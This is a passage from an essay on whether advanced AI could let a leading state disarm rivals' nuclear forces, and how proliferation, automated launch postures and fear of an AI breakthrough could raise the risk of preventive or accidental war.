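In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer piece, Pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. By that definition, the spread of nuclear weapons ought to make the advantage harder to get. If twenty states each had a force like North Korea's in the table, and the leader attacked them all, the chance of at least one warhead landing would be 45 per cent instead of 3 per cent. Twenty countries would also have different terrain and different command systems, so one clever method might not work on all of them. (It might if they had all bought the same launchers.)

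But the leader could attack one state at a time. The other nineteen would have to decide whether to risk their own cities for a country that might not be an ally, and most would probably stay out. The first attack, perhaps on a small, exposed arsenal, would also give the leader the real-world test that Fearon says a disarming strike can never have. The remaining states would learn from it too, and could scatter their weapons or put them on alert. Wide possession would therefore restrain an AI leader much better if the new forces could survive an attack, or if their owners had convincingly promised to defend one another.

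States whose weapons are vulnerable may also protect themselves in ways that endanger everybody. Horowitz (2026) expects that the less confident a nuclear state is in its second strike, the more likely it is to build AI into its forces in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. Goldstein and Salib think threatened governments might let more people order a launch, or set up systems that fire automatically unless somebody keeps stopping them. North Korea moved in this direction in 2022, when it declared that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, the Modern War Institute reports. Such measures would make an AI leader more cautious, but every state that adopted them would add to the risk of accidental war.

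### Fear of a breakthrough

Governments have to act before they know whether any of this is possible. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that the danger of war depends more on what leaders believe about advanced AI than on what it can actually do. The collection's editors, summarising his chapter, add that war could break out if one state feared that another was about to become capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible.

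The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM also depends on what the rival believes. In the earlier example, the rival acted on its own estimates of the danger, so it would have launched the same cyberattack even if the leading project had no real chance of dominating anyone.

Preparations short of war could begin even sooner. Pimpale expects worried states to enlarge their arsenals, give themselves less time to decide, and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors detect an attack. A false alarm is most dangerous under these conditions. Pruet and colleagues think the motive for a preventive attack would be weak if AI improved gradually, and much stronger if it improved in sudden jumps.

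Karl Mueller does not think such a war is likely. Leaders seldom knowingly take very large risks, and China might be content to let the United States go first and then copy what worked. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what advanced AI will do for its armed forces, but he admits its government would have trouble keeping expectations down because AI companies raise money by encouraging high expectations.
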